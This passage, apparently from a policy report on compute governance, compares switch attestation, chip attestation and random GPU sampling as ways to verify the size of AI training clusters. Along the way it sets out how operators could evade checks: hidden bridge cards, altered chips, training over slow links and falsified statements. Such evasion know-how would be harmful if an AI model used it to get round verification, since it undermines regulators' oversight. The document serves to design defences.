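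However, an inspector would find the extra cards more easily than altered chips. An inspector who opened 300 of the 2,592 compute trays at random would have about an 86% chance of opening at least one of the sixteen altered trays, and an extra card is visible. Examining 300 of the 10,368 GPUs would give about a 37% chance of including at least one of the sixteen altered chips, and the inspector might not recognise the tampering. If the operator had to alter 1% of the GPUs, the same sample would include at least one altered chip with 95% probability. Random sampling of GPUs therefore works well when an operator has to tamper with many chips, but poorly against a bridge that needs only sixteen.

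### Training over slow links

An operator can also avoid fast bridges by exchanging less data. In the example above, a single 100 Gbit/s link would take 160 seconds to carry the 2 TB. If the clusters averaged their results only every 100 steps and compressed them tenfold, the link would need 0.16 seconds per training step on average. Both savings are illustrative, and either may reduce model quality, but together they cut the bandwidth needed a thousandfold.

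This problem affects a switch statement that ignores links below a certain speed. It also affects a fixed set, whose limited outside connection might be fast enough for such a method. O'Gara and colleagues warn that regulators may eventually have to consider several clusters together, possibly in different countries and with different owners. Monitoring them would involve many more organisations and raise greater privacy concerns.

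Encrypted cluster formation could work somewhat better than switch attestation for clusters spread across sites, because key approval doesn't depend on distance or speed. If every exchange between guarantee processors required an approval, a slow exchange between continents would appear on the same list as a fast one within a rack. Attesting the switches at one site doesn't cover another site unless someone also attests the switches there.

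A verifier could instead tap the cables that leave a data center, without attesting the fabric or every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway whose work would probably be split among several devices, perhaps one for each pod of thousands of accelerators. A verifier would still have only a handful of devices to inspect at a site the size of the 10,368-GPU example.

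### Installed hardware, cost and privacy

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. If one started in January 2027, chips with the new hardware would displace the others roughly between late 2030 and late 2034.

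Changing firmware would be faster for both chips and switches, but Petrie and Aarne warn about physical attacks. A common one interrupts a chip's power supply just as the chip checks a firmware signature, which can make it accept altered code.

If the existing hardware isn't good enough, attesting the fabric has the advantage that replacing 216 switches costs far less than replacing 10,368 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest developers might accept extra costs of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% to meet a regulation, and 20% with high-level support. New switches would probably fit within the 5%, though replacing them would interrupt training.

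Secure enclosures also complicate cooling and repair. An enclosure around one GPU has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but inspectors would prefer that nobody open it after sealing, and GPUs fail regularly. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory. They add that this would be simpler in an NVL72 rack than in Google's TPU grids, where a failed chip disrupts the routes of other chips. A verifier who only wants reports could use simpler enclosures that show signs of opening, since the device wouldn't have to disable itself.

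Alpay and Alpay's timing measurements could substitute for attestation on chips that have no usable form of it, and they need no new hardware. Their method distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but a verifier checking a cluster of identical chips would need to distinguish GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that the method can do this. Their network measurements placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data center. That could support a rule about which country a chip is in, but an operator can refuse to run the test.

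Switch statements are less intrusive because they contain no model data, but they reveal a cluster's size and layout, which a company might regard as a trade secret. A guarantee processor has access to the work itself, so an operator would worry much more about a hidden function in it. However, it could disclose less than a switch. Petrie and colleagues propose that devices combine their detailed records and sign only a general claim, such as that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations. A group of chips could similarly sign that it had fewer than 6,000 members without giving the exact number.

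Where the key lookup in step 3 happens affects privacy. If the device stores the table, nobody outside learns how the operator arranges its clusters. An outside governance system would have to approve every cluster before it started work, so whoever runs that system would learn the size and timing of each job.

### Other users of the same switches

O'Gara and colleagues ask how regulators could enforce limits through network equipment without affecting people who don't train AI. High-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about those chips would affect few other buyers. But Ethernet switches also serve banks, hospitals and universities, and scientific supercomputers often use InfiniBand.

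The effect on users outside AI depends on whether the switch only reports its connections or also limits them. A weather service could leave signed port reports turned off and lose nothing. But if the switch limited how many devices it would connect, the weather service would need an exemption, and AI developers could try to obtain the exempt switches. Limits on NVLink switches would avoid most of this problem. Those switches connect only GPUs and chips designed to work with them, so the limits would affect few people outside AI and scientific computing.

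### Chips that name their peers and switches that confirm

Attesting the fabric makes most sense for a domestic regulator that wants results soon from a cooperative operator with a known site. Inspectors could examine every switch and use the switches' port lists to confirm that nothing else was attached, and the method would work with accelerators from any maker. Attesting every chip makes most sense between rivals that don't trust each other's sites, because a verifier wouldn't have to know how the operator had laid its cables if the enclosures resisted tampering.

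Attesting the fabric and attesting every chip could also cover some of each other's gaps. Suppose every GPU signs a list of the GPUs it has set up keys with, every back-end switch signs its port list, and the network cards provide reliable evidence of which GPU they serve. In a 10,368-GPU cluster, the verifier could compare the GPUs' statements with the switches' as follows.

| What the operator does | Evidence from the switches | Evidence from the GPUs |
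|---|---|---|
| Leaves 1,368 GPUs out of its reports | 1,368 live ports with no declared GPU | Declared GPUs name the missing ones if they worked together |
| Alters one lower switch to hide the 72 GPUs behind it | None from the altered switch | Other GPUs name the hidden ones if they worked together |
| Joins two declared clusters with extra network cards | None | GPUs in one cluster name GPUs in the other, unless the operator has compromised the chips at the bridge |
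| Has a GPU in another building answer for a declared one | A live port where the declared GPU should be | The distant GPU names the wrong peers |

In each case, at least one column can reveal the deception. To hide it, the operator would have to falsify evidence from both a switch and the GPUs that worked with the hidden ones, or compromise chips at a bridge. But if one company makes all the devices, a single failure there could affect both columns.

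A verifier could combine the two routes without attesting every chip at every check. It could collect the 216 switch statements, which would list 10,368 occupied ports, and then challenge 300 GPUs chosen at random from that list. If 1% of the entries were false, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The verifier would need 516 signed statements instead of 10,584, which recovers most of the reduction in signatures that is lost when every network card has to sign.

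The operator must not know in advance which GPUs the verifier will challenge, or it could prepare accurate entries for those GPUs and falsify the rest. The verifier should therefore collect the switch statements before it announces the sample. Each challenged GPU would also have to answer quickly, while the training run was still using the same keys.

Nvidia's check on H100 servers already compares the GPUs' lists of neighbours with the switches' lists, but only within one server. To extend it across racks, manufacturers would have to add signed neighbour lists to network cards and back-end switches, and decide how a GPU and its card identify each other.
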